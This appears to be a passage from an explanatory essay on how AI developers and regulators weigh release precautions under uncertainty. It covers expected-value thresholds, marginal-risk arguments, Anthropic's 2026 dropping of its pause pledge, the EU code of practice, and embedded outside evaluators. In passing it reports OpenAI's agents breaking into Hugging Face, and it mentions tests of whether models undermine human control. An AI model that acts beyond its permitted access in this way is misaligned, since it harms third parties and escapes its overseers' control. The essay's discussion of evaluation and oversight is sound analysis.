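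An official can still decide without knowing who is right. If the official gives the conservative estimate a 10 per cent chance of being correct and the realistic one 90 per cent, the weighted average is about 0.11 per cent, twice the cut-off. The two options break even when the conservative estimate has about a 4 per cent chance of being correct. Nobody can measure that chance either, but an official may find it easier to judge whether it is above 4 per cent than to choose between the two analysts.

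The cost of the precaution matters just as much. If the only effective precaution were a year's delay that cost the public $2 billion in lost benefits, the cut-off would be 2 per cent and even the conservative analyst would favour release. Someone could therefore reasonably support a filter but oppose a delay.

### Losses that an average can't handle

The rule adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. Suppose the developer in the example would pay only $1 billion of the $100 billion loss, because it would go bankrupt or the law would not hold it responsible for the rest. The company's own financial cut-off would then be 5 per cent, so it would save money by refusing the safeguards even if the conservative analyst were right. The people who caught the disease would bear most of the loss without having agreed to the risk.

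People can also be biased toward too much caution, since those who don't pay for a precaution may demand one that achieves little. American regulators eased a similar conflict over aircraft altimeters by charging most of the cost of replacing them to the companies that wanted the frequencies.

Averages work well for losses that a society can absorb, because good and bad years even out, but not for a loss from which it could not recover. Nobody can put a credible price on human extinction, and a high enough price would justify any precaution against any nonzero probability. One alternative is to set a maximum probability for the worst outcomes, as aviation does with its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) recommends explicit limits of this kind in future AI rules.

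Irreversibility is also a reason to wait if better evidence is on its way, above all before publishing a model's weights.

### The developers' case against strict thresholds

Developers argue that a strict threshold can have large downsides without preventing much harm. One reason is marginal risk, since *p* in the rule covers only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model, safeguards on the developer's own model would prevent nothing. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. Meta's framework also allows this reasoning, because it works backwards from catastrophic outcomes, and a high test score does not by itself show that a release would make such an outcome more likely.

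Another reason is the benefits that people would lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring great advances in medicine, science and poverty reduction. He thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

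Both arguments depend on what rivals do. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic already allowed each company to take its competitors' safeguards into account, and Anthropic went much further in 2026.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

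Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. By its reasoning, if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models, which could leave the world less safe.

Companies can each estimate their marginal risk correctly and still make the wrong decision together. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and either release would create the 1 per cent risk in the earlier example. Each can truthfully say that its own $50 million of safeguards would prevent nothing, because the other will release anyway. But if both added safeguards, they would spend $100 million and prevent an average loss of $1 billion. Anthropic concludes that third parties should decide which developers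 need to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

For now, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor a malicious insider could use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans include ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of AI development, but it won't guarantee that these will meet that standard.

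Anthropic still promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

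Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and in those cases neither promise binds it. The 2023 pledge applied regardless of any doubts about competitors. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

The argument also rests on a prediction, since Anthropic concedes that the situation of a careful developer pausing while others race ahead "has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its conduct in November 2026 suggests that a company can withstand a short delay. It postponed training its next model by six weeks and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new advanced models. It did this 11 days after its shares began trading, and Amodei called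 such delays costly. However, a six-week delay is poor evidence of what would happen if Anthropic stopped for a year.

### Replies to the developers

Critics reply first that small marginal risks accumulate. If each of ten releases makes an attack in a given year 10 per cent more likely, the chance ends up 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, instead of with the last release, would reveal the increase. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for new chemical and biological weapons has such a baseline, and the policy gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

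Anthropic has added two other checks. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. These checks make the argument harder to use casually, but all companies could still use it at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

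Critics can also object that the estimates come from the companies that want to release the models. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether those risks are unavoidable depends partly on whether rivals would also slow down if Anthropic did, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to assume they wouldn't.

Even a well-founded change to a safety margin can give a company more freedom. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a fixed sixfold buffer in its testing method with informal estimates of how much its models might improve. It said the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. That was fair, but the change also left outsiders without a number to hold the company to.

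Amodei replies that competition can also improve safety. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He says leading the field makes Anthropic's example more powerful, but admits that it also speeds up everyone's progress. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replied that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

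The reply about irreversible harm is the hardest for developers to answer. Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from accidents, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that an AI-enabled epidemic or a loss of control might leave no chance to learn from them. The argument is much weaker for small, reversible harms. It also doesn't automatically favour a pause, because the outcome Amodei fears, an authoritarian state gaining the lead, might be irreversible too.

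### Who has to prove what

When no test can establish how likely harm is, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. The EU's code puts much of that burden on developers, who must justify a release and its safety margin in advance. The European Commission also expects them to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

Two of the code's opening principles are in tension. One recognises the importance of *precaution*, particularly where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and tells developers to consider where current trends in AI are heading. The other requires *proportionality*, so that scrutiny matches the size of the risk. A developer that thinks a risk is small can cite proportionality to justify less testing, but testing less makes the developer less likely to find out that the risk is large. Precaution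 is a good answer to that argument, but it does not determine how much evidence is enough.

The legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025. The code requires independent evaluators as well as the company's own tests, but AI Frontiers notes it doesn't cover models a company uses only internally.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. If complying cost €50 million, a company that cared only about money would comply if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 3.3 per cent. The code's effect on such a company therefore depends heavily on how likely the EU is to enforce it.

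Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, so in December 2026 that duty had not yet begun.

### The evaluators promised in September

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, explains that outside testers had often seen only the finished model, shortly before its public release. They therefore could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

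By mid-October Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one organisation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

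This puts outsiders in a much better position than usual. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier assessment, noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is among the evaluators with the most to contribute on biological attackers, but it has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

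OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are narrower:

- A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave.
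- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms do give the assessors some independence. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

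The access OpenAI currently gives assessors falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

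Assessors also need time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand.

Their findings may also have no effect. Anthropic's chief executive and policy officer normally make the company's final decision about risk, and METR has no power to block a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if the results have little influence on decisions.

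### What each side gains from pessimism or optimism

The table shows who chose the assumptions in each arrangement by December 2026, with the radio disputes for comparison.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assumptions | Who can challenge them |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own framework | The developer | Outsiders, using what it publishes |
| The EU code | The developer, which must justify them | The EU's AI Office and outside evaluators |
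| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic for its own decisions, METR for its own assessment | METR, in public and with few redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor agree the scope | The assessors, within that scope |
| American radio rules | The regulator, after hearing both sides | The companies affected, in court |

A developer about to release a model benefits when people judge its model safe and its rivals' models dangerous, since both judgments make its own safeguards look less necessary. Its incentives change if strict rules would burden its competitors more. Established satellite operators similarly gained from pessimistic estimates of the interference newcomers would cause. A developer that sells access to a closed model might sincerely warn about open-weight models and also profit if governments restricted them.

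Evaluators who find a danger gain attention and show that their work is needed, but a company that dislikes their findings may not invite them back. Anthropic tries to reduce this pressure by excluding reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar firms. However, Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as does OpenAI.

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The main difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. If a regulator appointed AI evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers, they would have less reason to please the company they were examining. But officials have their own bias, because people blame them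 for an epidemic they failed to prevent but rarely for a medicine that arrived a year late.
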